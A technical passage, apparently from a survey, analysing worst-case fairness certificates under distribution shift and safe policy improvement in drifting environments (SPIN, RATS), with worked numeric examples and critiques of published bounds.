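The worst-case formulas for chi-square and Wasserstein balls apply to an average over the whole population, such as an overall error rate. A limit on the gap between women's and men's approval rates is harder to certify because each rate is an average within one group. Its denominator is the group's share of the population, and a shift can change both the numerator and the denominator.

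A ball around the whole population also gives a small group little protection. In a chi-square ball with a radius of 0.04, an overall approval rate of 50% can move by at most 10 percentage points. But if a group makes up 5% of the population and the whole shift happens inside it, the distance within the group can be 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and an approval rate of 50% in that group can move by 45 points.

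Much of the theory of Wasserstein balls assumes that a small change in a person's record changes the loss only slightly. Decisions with a threshold violate this assumption, because a single exam point can turn a refusal into an approval. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that the standard bounds therefore do not apply to most fairness measures.

### A separate limit for each group

Chen and colleagues deal with the denominators by measuring the shift within each protected group. They let the groups' sizes vary, since these do not affect the gap, and assume a maximum shift B for each group. Their certificate is the largest gap possible under these limits.

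Under covariate shift, B limits the chi-square distance between the group's old and new feature distributions. If r is the group's approval rate at the source, then

deployment gap ≤ source gap + Σ √( B · r(1 − r) ),

where the sum runs over the two groups. Each term is the chi-square formula for one group, and adding them allows the two rates to move in opposite directions. With the same B for women and men, this is the calculation that restricted the lender to a radius of 0.0001. The bound holds even if the relation between features and outcomes changes as well, because approvals depend only on the features.

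Chen and colleagues derive the bound for people who change their features to win approval. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people less than m below the threshold τ may move above it, with a higher chance the closer they start. The printed result adds (2/3)·m·τ(1 − τ) to the gap for each group, but it should add the square root of that amount. Suppose τ is 0.5 for both groups, and m is 0.1 in one group and zero in the other. The printed formula limits the gap to 0.017, but approvals in the first group rise from 50% to 55%, which makes the gap 0.05. With the square root, the limit is 0.13, which is valid but more than twice the real gap.

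Under label shift, B limits the change in the outcome's prevalence within each group. The gap between two groups can then grow by at most

Σ B · |TPR − FPR|.

If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups and each prevalence may change by 5 points, the gap between their approval rates can grow by 0.06. It grows that much only if prevalence rises in one group and falls in the other. If prevalence rises by 5 points in both, the gap does not change. In a simulated population, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the bound was close to the true change when the groups' approval rates moved in opposite directions and too high when they moved together.

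They also compared the bounds with real changes, using 1,599,229 census records from the 50 American states. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with separate thresholds for women and men. A statistical test suggested that states differed mostly in the features, while changes from 2014 to 2018 were mostly in the outcome. So they applied the covariate-shift bound to models from one state used in another, and the label-shift bound to models from 2014 used in the same state in 2018.

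For the change over time, the label-shift bound exceeded the actual growth of the approval gap but was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on the approval gap was useful only for some choices of thresholds. The bound on equalized odds was too high, though it became tighter for accurate classifiers. These results are encouraging because real shifts only roughly fit the assumptions. However, computing the label-shift bound requires the change in each group's share of high earners, which someone deploying a model in 2014 would have had to forecast.

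### Splitting the population into cells

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, instead bound the model's average loss in every deployment population that is within a given distance of the source and in which the outcome is equally common in every protected group. They reason that a model can satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together in such a population, so a high loss there suggests that the model has learned a bias from its training data.

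A low average loss does not by itself limit the gaps between groups. A model with an average error rate of 5% can be wrong about everyone in a cell (the people who share a protected group and an outcome) if that cell contains 5% of the population. Kang and colleagues prove that both gaps are at most ε if the error rate is at most ε in every cell.

They measure shifts by the Hellinger distance H, which lies between 0 and 1. For small shifts, the chi-square distance is about 8H². The Hellinger distance is convenient because it splits neatly over the cells. If pᵢ and qᵢ are cell i's shares of the source and deployment populations, and Hᵢ is the distance within the cell, then

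1 − H² = Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) · (1 − Hᵢ²).

A limit on H therefore restricts changes in the cells' shares and changes inside the cells together.

If only the cells' shares change, every Hᵢ is zero and each cell keeps its average loss. Equal prevalence makes each cell's share the product of a group's share and an outcome's share. With two groups and two outcomes, one group's share and one outcome's share therefore determine all four cells' shares. The certificate is then tight, meaning that some population in the set reaches it.

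This problem is not convex in general, because the average loss contains products of the unknown shares, so standard solvers can miss the maximum. Kang and colleagues state that it is convex and that these solvers can find the maximum. Suppose the four cells are equally large, and the model is wrong for 30% of qualified women, 27% of unqualified men and nobody else. Within a Hellinger distance of about 0.2 of this population, the error rate reaches its maximum of 17.1% when women and qualified people each make up 70% of the population, and has a lower peak of 15.9% when each makes up 30%. A solver that stops at the lower peak will report a certificate that is too low. With two unknowns, a search over a fine grid avoids this.

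When the mix of people within each cell may also change, the method bounds each cell's loss using its mean, variance and largest possible value. It divides the range of possible shares into small pieces and takes the highest bound over all of them. This certificate is not tight, because the bound for a cell may exceed the largest loss that a permitted shift can cause.

Kang and colleagues tested small neural networks on six data sets and generated 30,000 shifted populations to compare with the certificate. When only the shares changed, the worst generated populations usually came close to the certificate. When the cells changed as well, the certificate was looser but still informative. The generated populations satisfied the method's premises by design, so the experiment measures how tight the certificate is, not how well the premises fit real shifts.

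The certificate is tight partly because it covers only populations in which the groups have equal prevalence. If two equally large groups have prevalences of 30% and 50%, every such population is at least about 0.07 from the source in Hellinger distance, so no certificate exists for a smaller radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the populations closest to the source, where the groups still differ. For a limit on equalized odds, the method is also unnecessary when only the cells' shares change, because the error rates within each cell stay the same.

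### Moving people across the decision boundary

Ehyaei and colleagues certify the fairness gap itself. For demographic parity between women and men, the gap is the difference between their approval rates. If women and men make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, this gap equals the average of a score f, which is 1/p₀ for each approved woman, −1/p₁ for each approved man, and zero for everyone refused. A model is ε-Wasserstein distributionally fair if the absolute value of this average is at most ε for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the sample.

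If p₀ and p₁ could vary within the ball, f would change with the distribution and the dual formula for averages would not apply directly. Ehyaei and colleagues keep p₀ and p₁ fixed through their choice of cost function. The cost of changing only a person's features is the distance between the old and new features, while the cost of changing the protected attribute or the label is infinite.

To lower the women's rate relative to the men's, a shift must cause approved women to be refused or refused men to be approved. Each change uses up part of the radius, measured by the person's distance to the decision boundary. The estimator, DRUNE, computes these distances, ranks people by how much the gap would grow per unit of distance, and works down the list until the shift has used up the radius.

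For example, suppose there are 200 women and 800 men, the passing score is 60, and the ball allows scores to change by 0.02 points on average, or 20 points in total. Ten women score 60, ten score 61, and many men score 59. Refusing one more woman changes the women's approval rate by 0.5 percentage points, while approving one more man changes the men's by 0.125. The gap between the two rates widens most if the ten women at 60 drop to 59, which uses 10 points, and five of the women at 61 also drop to 59, which uses the other 10. The gap then grows by 7.5 percentage points. The same 20 points could change the overall approval rate by at most 2 percentage points.

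The ranking step gives the exact worst case for the sample if the distances are correct. For a linear model, the distances have a simple formula. For a curved boundary, DRUNE uses Newton's method to search for the nearest boundary point, but the method may converge to one farther away, which makes the distance too large and the certificate too low.

Ehyaei and colleagues also show how the threshold affects small shifts. With the squared distances they use in their experiments, the gap can grow by an amount proportional to ρ², where ρ is the radius, if nobody is close to the boundary. If there are people right up to the boundary, the possible growth is proportional to ρ^(2/3). Reducing the radius tenfold then reduces the possible growth by a factor of less than five, compared with a hundred when nobody is close to the boundary.

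The paper's finite-sample theorem accounts for sampling error. If the sample is large enough for the chosen radius, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the certificate (the worst gap over the ball) is at least the true gap in the source population, simultaneously for every model in the family. The paper describes this as a guarantee under distribution shift, but the inequality covers only the source population. A deployment guarantee would require the certificate to be at least the worst gap over a ball around the source population. The paper also presents the theorem as equivalent to another of its results, but that result bounds the certificate from above.

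The simplest proof of the missing inequality also fails. It requires the source population to be close to the sample, so that a slightly larger ball around the sample contains every relevant shift. But a random sample hardly ever has exactly the population's proportions of groups and labels, and the infinite cost then makes the distance between the two infinite. Another proof may follow from the general theory that Ehyaei and colleagues build on, but they do not give one.

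The experiments mostly test sampling error too. Ehyaei and colleagues compared older with younger applicants for home-equity credit. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each, trained a classifier on each sample, and set the radius to 0.01 (a table in the appendix gives 0.001). The certified gap was typically larger than the gap in the full data set, which served as the true value. No applicants came from a shifted population. With 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, an ordinary one-sided confidence bound would add about 5 percentage points to the measured gap, and the paper does not show that the certificate is tighter than this.

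### Changes in groups and labels

Because of the infinite cost, every distribution in the ball has the same proportions of groups and labels as the sample, however large the radius. For example, the certificate covers changes in the features of women who repay their loans, but not changes in the share of women or in the share of women who repay.

Leaving out the share of women is harmless here, but leaving out the prevalence of the outcome matters for demographic parity. In the earlier disease example, a rise in prevalence widened the gap from zero to 0.12, and no radius would have covered that rise.

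Even if changing a person's region adds only a finite amount to the distance between populations, the ball contains only populations with the old proportions of groups and labels. If applicants from region b default more often, opening branches there changes the label proportions, so the new population lies outside the ball, whatever its radius.

A certificate for both kinds of change would need limits on the proportions and a separate ball for each cell, here each combination of region and sex. The test would combine the worst rate in each cell's ball for every permitted set of proportions. The user would have to justify the limits on the proportions and the size of each ball, and the algorithm would need enough data in every cell to bound its rate. Kang and colleagues come closest to this design, but they bound average loss and require equal prevalence.

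Such a certificate quickly uses up the available margin in the lender's model. The model meets its limit when region b supplies between 17% and 50% of applicants. If each approval rate within a region may also move by 1 percentage point (a chi-square radius of about 0.0004 in each cell), the gap can be 2 points worse, and the permitted range shrinks to between 23% and 43%. If the rates may move by 2.5 points, the model passes only when region b's share is exactly one-third.

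### Whether the certificates are vacuous

A common objection to worst-case certificates is that their bounds are vacuous, meaning that no useful model can meet them. This objection is often right for shifts with no assumed structure. The new image collections implied chi-square distances of at least 0.10. With that distance in both groups and approval rates near 50%, the covariate-shift bound allows the gap to grow by 0.32. Few fairness limits allow an increase that large. Under label shift with 5-point changes in prevalence, the corresponding increase was 0.06.

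A bound can be tight and still be useless, as the lender's was for a chi-square ball of radius 1, so tightness does not answer the objection. Linking the groups' shifts could help, because a recession that raises defaults among women will probably also raise them among men, and the two effects on the gap would partly cancel.

A loose bound can still be enough when a model's fairness gap is well below the limit. If the model approves 10% of women and 10% of men, and each group may shift by a chi-square distance of 0.01, the gap can grow from zero to at most 0.06. That bound would be loose if the gap in deployment were 0.01, but it would still show that the model meets a limit of 0.10. Of the three papers, only the one by Chen and colleagues compares its bounds with changes between real populations. Its results favour certificates that assume a specific and roughly correct kind of shift.

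### Language models and new prompts

For a language model, the deployment distribution includes the prompts that users write. Recent certificates mostly assume that this distribution stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the design of Thomas and colleagues to training guided by people's judgements of answers, and its guarantee covers only the source distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge other models' answers, and requires a new labelled sample if the prompt distribution changes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) assumes independent draws from one calibration distribution, and warns that new users or a different mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate. *BEAVER* (2025) certifies risk over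 a stated distribution, using 300 sampled prompts per task. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one given prompt. None of these guarantees covers a set of possible prompt distributions.

Changing how a prompt presents a task can raise a model's error rate, even when the kind of task stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that lets a model decline to answer when it is too uncertain. The threshold for declining is meant to keep the error rate among the model's answers below 10%. With more formal wording, the error rate was 7.8%. With a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps, it was 20.3%. A new threshold based on examples of such prompts reduced it to 6.7%. A rise from 7.8% to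 20.3% implies a chi-square distance of at least 0.22. To keep the error rate below 10% throughout a ball of that size, the model could be wrong in only about 2.5% of its answers to the original prompts.

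## What must be assumed to bound performance in a changing environment

The lender's problem involves one old population and one new one. Other systems run for years while conditions drift, so each day's data come from a slightly different environment. For example, software may set insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The patient's sensitivity to insulin changes over time, so a dosing rule that works well in spring may work badly in autumn.

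### A sequence of decision problems

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) treats such cases as a nonstationary decision process, a sequence of decision problems M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, one for each episode. In the insulin case, an episode is a day with 1,440 one-minute steps. At each step the policy chooses an action based on the patient's state and earns a reward, and the patient moves to a new state. The possible states and actions never change. The rewards and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed within an episode but may change from one episode to the next.

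The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. J(π, i) denotes the expected return of policy π in episode i, averaged over all randomness in that episode, including which version of the environment occurs.

The data D come from episodes 1 to k, and the system already uses an accepted policy π₀, such as a doctor's prescription. The goal is that a new policy does no worse than π₀ in a named future episode, h episodes ahead:

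Pr( J(a(D), k + h) ≥ J(π₀, k + h) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Researchers call this safe policy improvement, and it is a high-confidence constraint guarantee with g(π) = J(π₀, k + h) − J(π, k + h). (Chandak and colleagues write α for the failure tolerance and δ for the number of episodes ahead.) If no candidate passes the safety test, the algorithm keeps π₀, for which g is exactly zero. The doctor's prescription may also work better or worse in the future, so the standard here is unknown, unlike the lender's fixed limit of 0.05.

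Ignoring drift is risky even when it is slow. Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose user's interests change with the seasons, and ran an algorithm that assumed a stationary environment, with a tolerance of 5%. The algorithm never violated the constraint when the environment was stationary, but it did so 19.8% of the time at the slowest of three drift speeds and 11.9% of the time at the fastest. They attribute the lower rate at the fastest speed to more variable returns, which widen the confidence intervals, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often.

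### Why arbitrary change rules out a useful guarantee

If the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's return in a future episode could take any value between its minimum and maximum, whatever happened in the first k episodes. For example, suppose the algorithm either keeps the current insulin policy or switches to one alternative. Two futures could be identical up to episode k and then differ, with the alternative better than the current policy in one and worse in the other.

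The data have the same distribution in both futures, so the algorithm switches with the same probability in both. In the second future every switch is a violation, so this probability can be at most δ. The algorithm must therefore keep the old policy with probability at least 1 − δ in the first future too, however much data it has and however good the alternative looks. To switch more often in the first future, it needs an assumption that rules out the second.

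### A limit on the speed of change

One such assumption limits how much the environment can change between consecutive episodes. For every state and action, let the expected reward change by at most εR. Let the probabilities of the next states change by at most εP, which is the sum of the absolute changes. If rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, Chandak and colleagues prove that the expected return of any policy changes by at most

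L = γ·Rmax·εP/(1 − γ)² + εR/(1 − γ)

per episode, and so by at most hL over h episodes.

The proof uses the fact that the expected return is the average reward per step multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the discount weights. This average weights each state by the share of discounted time the policy spends there. A change in rewards moves the average by at most εR, which gives the second term. A change in transitions alters the shares of time by at most γεP/(1 − γ) in total, since one changed transition can affect which states the policy visits for many later steps. Multiplying this by Rmax and by 1/(1 − γ) gives the first term.

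If γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1, εP = 0.001 and εR = 0, then L = 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, and returns lie between −100 and 100. After about 20 episodes, the bound is as wide as the whole range of returns. Comparing two policies is harder, because one may get worse while the other improves. For a guarantee to hold ten episodes ahead, the new policy would need a lead of 198 out of a possible 200. With γ = 0.9, L is 0.09 and returns lie between −10 and 10, so the bound takes about 220 episodes to cover the range.

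Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds with equality, but it has γ = 0, which removes the term with (1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst case for any γ. They show that the linear formula overstates large changes because it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. For rewards between −1 and 1 that do not themselves change, and a total change E in the transition probabilities, their result gives a largest possible change in return of

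2 · [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − E/2)) ].

After 20 episodes E is 0.02, and the largest change is 99.5 instead of 198. This is still half the range, and a change this large can occur. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and loses 1 per step once it has failed. At first it never fails. Twenty episodes later, it has a 1% chance of failing at each step and, once it fails, stays broken for the rest of the episode. Its expected return falls from 100 to 0.5. A sharper proof cannot rule out such a drop, so a stronger guarantee needs a stronger assumption.

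A limit on the speed of drift also restricts how much old data can help. Suppose the drift is a thousand times slower, so that L is about 0.01, and a policy's returns have a standard deviation of 20. Estimating the next episode's expected return from the average of the last n episodes then requires a margin of about 33/√n for chance (at δ = 0.05) and up to 0.005n for drift. The total margin is smallest, at 3.3, when n is about 220. With 2,000 episodes, it would be 10.7, of which 10 is for drift.

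The user also has to supply εP and εR because, as with the radius of an ambiguity set, past data alone cannot settle them.

### A smooth trend in each policy's performance

Chandak and colleagues therefore make a different assumption, which concerns the performance of each policy instead of the environment. They assume that

J(π, i) = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + w_dφ_d(i).

The user chooses the functions φ, which are features of time such as a constant, the episode number, or sines and cosines of various periods. The weights w are unknown and may differ between policies. Performance in each episode may also deviate randomly from the trend, provided the deviations average zero and are independent of each other.

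If a constant is the only feature, this is the usual assumption that performance is stationary. Adding the episode number allows a linear trend, and adding sines and cosines allows seasonal cycles. Performance can change at any speed, so a policy's expected return may fall from 90 to −10 in 20 days if it follows the chosen kind of curve. The random deviations need not be normally distributed or equally large in every episode. The method requires no model of the environment, only one estimate of the policy's performance per episode.

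Under this assumption, old data remain useful because every past episode helps to determine the weights. However, forecasting is harder than averaging. If n episodes have deviations with standard deviation σ, a fitted constant has a standard error of σ/√n. A fitted straight line has a standard error of about 2σ/√n for the next episode and about 5.3σ/√n for one that is n episodes ahead.

The assumption excludes several common situations:

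- **Jumps.** A robot may suffer damage, get new sensors or face a new task. Its performance then changes at once, and the old trend is no guide to the new one.
- **Correlated deviations.** An infection that lasts a week lowers a patient's results on several days in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and fades geometrically, the true variance of a long-run average is three times what the formula for independent days gives. A one-sided bound with a nominal error rate of 5% then fails about 17% of the time.
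- **Trends outside the chosen features.** The number of features stays fixed as data accumulate, so the same pattern has to persist through the whole history and into the future. Chandak and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models, which predict each value from recent ones, could follow local changes better.
- **Drift caused by past actions.** The method treats the drift as something that happens regardless of what the policy does.

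They also suggest running goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether the data depart from the chosen curve by more than chance would explain. Such a test can reject a bad set of features, but passing it is weak evidence that the curve will hold at a distant episode.

Suppose the advantage of a new insulin policy over the current one follows a yearly cycle, 3·sin(2πi/360), where i counts days. The data cover the 91 days from i = −45 to i = 45, when the curve stays within 0.1 of the best straight line. Daily estimates of the advantage have a standard deviation of 5, so no test could detect the difference between the curve and the line. At 150 days after the data end, the line predicts an advantage of 9.6, but the true value is −0.8. A safety test based on the line, with δ = 0.05, would release the worse policy in nearly 80% of data sets.

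A user with a longer history could hold out the last 150 days and check how well the earlier data predict them. This would expose the error in the example. But no test on past data can distinguish two environments that behave identically up to episode k and differ afterward, so the belief that the pattern will continue has to come from knowledge of the process, such as what drives a patient's insulin sensitivity.

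### Planning for the worst admissible change

An agent can also use a limit on the speed of change to choose actions that do well under the worst change the limit allows. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) studies an agent that knows exactly how its environment works now but not how it will change. The environment may change at every step, not only between episodes. The paper limits the change in transition probabilities, measured by Wasserstein distance, so shifting probability to a nearby state counts for less than shifting it to a distant one.

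The RATS algorithm builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes. At each step it picks the best action, assuming the worst rewards and transitions allowed. The allowed set grows in proportion to the number of steps from the present. To keep the search manageable, RATS limits only how far each future model can differ from the present one, not from the one just before it. The search therefore also includes impossible sequences that swing from one extreme to another, which makes RATS more pessimistic than necessary.

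The printed formula for the worst transition can err in the other direction. It moves probability towards the state with the lowest value, even when moving it to a nearer state would lower the expected value more. Suppose the next state is certain to have value 1, a state at distance 1 has value 0, and a state at distance 10 has value −1. With a radius of 0.1, the formula moves 1% of the probability to the distant state, which lowers the expected value to 0.98. Moving 10% to the nearer state would lower it to 0.90. In such cases the value RATS computes is not a valid lower bound.

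Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with a goal on each side of the start and holes next to the paths. The right-hand goal was closer. Over time, one or both paths became slippery. A planner that ignored the drift always went right, while RATS always started to the left, which was safer if the ground became slippery. RATS had more stable returns across the different kinds of drift. Its average return in the worst 5% of runs was higher even than that of a planner that knew how the environment would change and maximised average return over all runs. But when only the left path became slippery, the planner that ignored the drift did better than RATS. A good worst-case return therefore does not show that a new policy beats the current one in the environment that actually occurs.

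RATS also takes a lot of computation. With 20 states and 4 actions, a tree of depth six can have 80⁶, or about 260 billion, end points. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) avoids the full search by training a policy against an adversary, a second learned policy that changes physical properties of a simulated robot. Standard robust methods let the adversary set new values at every step, so a pendulum's mass could jump back and forth. Zouitine and colleagues limit the change per step to 0.001 of a property's range, although a property could still cross the whole range over 1,000 steps.

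Each method was scored on five simulated robots against an adversary with this speed limit. Scores were scaled so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, a standard robust method, gets 1. Adding the speed limit to M2TD3's training raised its average score to 2.9. When the properties stayed fixed at their worst values, M2TD3 scored about the same with the limit (1.02) as without it (1.00). These scores are not guarantees, because a learned adversary may miss the worst change.

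### Weaker promises in recent work

Some recent methods allow arbitrary change but limit only the total violation over a long period. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses one action in each of T rounds. They cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that, when constraints change arbitrarily, no algorithm can ensure that both its total violation and its total loss in excess of the best fixed strategy's grow more slowly than T.

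Stradi and colleagues prove bounds on total violation of order √T + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the sum over all rounds of the distance between each round's average constraint values and the single set of fixed values that makes this sum smallest. The bound is more useful for occasional disturbances than for steady drift. If one action's constraint value rises by 0.00001 per round, C is about 250 after 10,000 rounds but 25,000 after 100,000. Because the bound limits only the total violation, it also cannot replace a guarantee for a particular episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) treats stricter constraints, but it allows only the losses to change arbitrarily and assumes that the constraint costs come from one fixed distribution.

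Other methods forecast the change and adjust to it. The method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the predicted speed of change by the speed at which the system has recently adapted. If the ratio is above 1, the system tightens its safety limits in advance. In a simulated motorway merge, this led to fewer safety violations than fixed limits did. The safety claims assume that forecasts are accurate, that change is bounded and that a safe action exists at every step. The experiment only partly tests forecast accuracy, because the system reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator instead of inferring them from its own observations.

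## Testing a new policy against forecasts of its performance

Suppose a clinic has ten days of records and wants to know whether a new insulin policy would beat the current one. The new policy would have scored 10 on the first day, 9.5 on the second and so on down to 5.5 on the tenth. The current policy scores 7 every day. The new policy has the higher average, 7.75, but it has been worse since the eighth day. If the decline continues, it will score 4.5 on day 12, and even the average of the last three days, 6, will be an overestimate.

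Chandak and colleagues designed SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings) to compare forecasts instead of averages. They assume that each policy's expected performance follows a smooth curve over time. Like other Seldonian algorithms, SPIN uses one part of the records to choose a candidate policy and the other to test it. The test estimates how the candidate and the current policy would each have done in every past episode, fits a curve to each policy's estimates and extends the curve to a future episode. SPIN switches to the candidate only if a lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above an upper bound on the current policy's forecast.

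### Estimating how a policy would have done

The records show what happened under old policies. To estimate how another policy π would have done in episode i, SPIN uses importance weights:

Ĵᵢ(π) = Σₜ ρₜ · γᵗ · Rₜ.

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The weight ρₜ is the product, over all steps up to t, of the ratio of π's probability of taking the recorded action to the old policy's probability of taking it.

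Suppose an undiscounted episode has two steps with rewards of 3 and 5. The old policy took each of the recorded actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate would take them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. The first reward gets the weight 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the second gets 1.6 × (0.6 / 0.5) = 1.92. The estimate is 1.6 × 3 + 1.92 × 5 = 14.4, although the actual score was 8. The second action doesn't affect the first reward's weight because it came after that reward.

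A single estimate can be far off, but its average over all possible episodes is the true performance. The support condition here is that the old policy gives every action at least some fixed positive probability in every state, so the system has to vary the dose a little. SPIN's search for a candidate gives a bonus to policies that keep some randomness, because their records will be used to evaluate later candidates.

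### Turning the estimates into a forecast

In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues introduced the forecasting step as part of an algorithm called Prognosticator. Let Y be the column of past estimates and Φ a table with one row of time features for each past episode. Least squares gives the forecast for h episodes ahead:

Ĵ(k + h) = φ(k + h) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · ΦᵀY.

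The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates. When a straight line is fitted to ten days of estimates to forecast day 12, the weights rise from −0.25 on day 1 to 0.45 on day 10 and add up to 1. The first four weights are negative because a higher score on those days makes the decline steeper, which lowers the forecast. For the new insulin policy, the forecast is 4.5.

The negative weights also help find policies whose performance is improving. A policy that would have scored 2 on the first day and half a point more on each later day reaches 6.5 on day 10. It would have scored below the current policy on all ten days, but its forecast for day 12 is 7.5. An average with positive weights could not rank it above a policy that always scores 7, even if it gave recent days more weight.

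Prognosticator searches for the policy with the best forecast but has no safety test. In three simulations, it handled drift better than a method that learned only from the latest episodes and one that weighted all past episodes equally. Each method ran with the best of 2,000 combinations of settings, so these results show what Prognosticator can achieve after careful tuning.

If the environment is stationary, the forecast is still unbiased, provided the features include a constant and the estimates are independent. However, a fitted trend needs a wider margin.

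The printed seasonal features are sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx), where n is a whole number. If x is the episode number, every sine is zero and every cosine is one, so the user has to rescale time first. Rescaling the whole record to length 1 would also be a mistake, because the fitted curve would then repeat after the last episode. With a ten-day record, the forecast for day 11 would equal the fitted value for day 1, so after a steady decline the forecast would wrongly show a recovery.

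### Measuring uncertainty with the wild bootstrap

A forecast needs a margin for error, but there is only one history from which to estimate it. Bootstrap methods create artificial data sets that resemble the real one and measure how much the forecast varies among them. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, which keeps each episode's error in its original position and randomly flips its sign.

The table shows five episodes with a straight-line trend.

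| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated performance | 9 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Fitted line | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Residual | +1 | −2 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Weight in the forecast | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Series after flipping the first and last residuals | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The line forecasts 13 for episode 6. To get the standard error, SPIN multiplies each residual by its weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root, which gives 1.36.

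Next, it flips the sign of each residual with probability one-half, adds the results to the fitted line and fits a new line. Flipping the first and last residuals gives the series in the bottom row of the table. Its forecast is 15.4, with a standard error of 0.81. The t statistic is the difference between the new and original forecasts divided by the new standard error, (15.4 − 13)/0.81 = 2.95.

One residual is zero, so there are only 16 different sign patterns. Their t statistics run from −2.95 to 2.95, and the 95th percentile is 2.95. SPIN assumes that the error of the real forecast, divided by its standard error, varies the same way. The lower bound at a 5% error rate is therefore 13 − 2.95 × 1.36 = 9.0. A normal approximation would use 1.65 instead of 2.95 and give 10.8, which is too high for five episodes. In the experiments, SPIN drew 500 random patterns for each safety test.

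Chandak and colleagues explain why the more common methods do not suit this problem:

- The pairs bootstrap draws episodes at random together with their results, but episode numbers are a fixed sequence, not a random sample.
- The residual bootstrap shuffles the errors among episodes, which assumes that all episodes are equally noisy. Importance sampling makes an episode much noisier if the old policy differed a lot from the candidate.
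- The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive episodes and assumes a stationary process.
- The ordinary t-test requires errors that are normal and equally variable.

The wild bootstrap allows for unequal noise, but flipping signs makes the artificial errors symmetric. Errors from importance sampling are often skewed, with many small errors in one direction and a few huge ones in the other.

The proof also shows only that, as the number of past episodes grows, the probability of the interval containing the true future performance approaches the chosen level. It gives no guarantee for any finite number of episodes, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian. The theorem applies to sine and cosine features and requires independent episodes. SPIN's own updates can break this independence, because earlier results determine which policy produces the later records.

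### Comparing the two policies

SPIN uses the same test data to forecast the performance of the current policy and the candidate policy, and it gives each of the two bounds half the failure tolerance, δ/2.

The candidate search uses the other part of the data to look for the policy with the highest lower bound, because a policy with a good but uncertain forecast would probably fail the test. The search has to compute this bound for many policies, so it uses a faster and less accurate version of the bootstrap.

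Two separate bounds make the test stricter than necessary. If both forecasts have the same standard error and δ is 5%, the candidate's forecast has to be 3.9 standard errors higher to pass, using a normal approximation. SPIN could instead subtract the two policies' estimates in each episode and forecast the difference, with a single bound at the full δ. The candidate would then need a lead of 2.3 standard errors if the errors are independent, and less if a bad day lowers both estimates. Forecasting the difference requires no new assumption, because if both performances follow the chosen features, so does their difference.

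### Results in simulations

Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with an algorithm that runs a safety test on average past performance, as if the environment were stationary. The first simulation was their seasonal recommender system, in which the existing policy was close to the best one for the first episode. The comparison covered 1,000 combinations of settings for each method and speed of drift, with ten runs of each. The results are averages over all of them, which is closer to what an ordinary user would get than the result of the best combination. With δ = 5% and an even split of the data, they were:

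| Speed of drift | Violations, SPIN | Violations, stationary test | Improvement, SPIN | Improvement, stationary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A violation means the algorithm used a policy worse than the existing one. The improvement is the average gain over the existing policy on a normalised scale. Without drift, SPIN gained less than the stationary test because it allowed for a trend that wasn't there. With drift, SPIN gained at least twice as much as the stationary test and had far fewer violations.

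The stationary test did worst when the drift was slowest. The insulin example shows how this can happen. Suppose the current policy is known to score 7, and the new policy's past scores are known exactly. A test on averages treats the new policy's decline from 10 to 5.5 as random noise. At an error rate of 2.5%, the lower bound on the average is 7.75 − 1.08 = 6.67, so the test keeps the current policy. If the new policy had declined more slowly, from 9.1 to 6.4, the average would be the same but the scores would vary less. The bound would rise to 7.10, and the test would release the new policy, even though its score would fall to 5.8 by day 12, below the current policy's 7.

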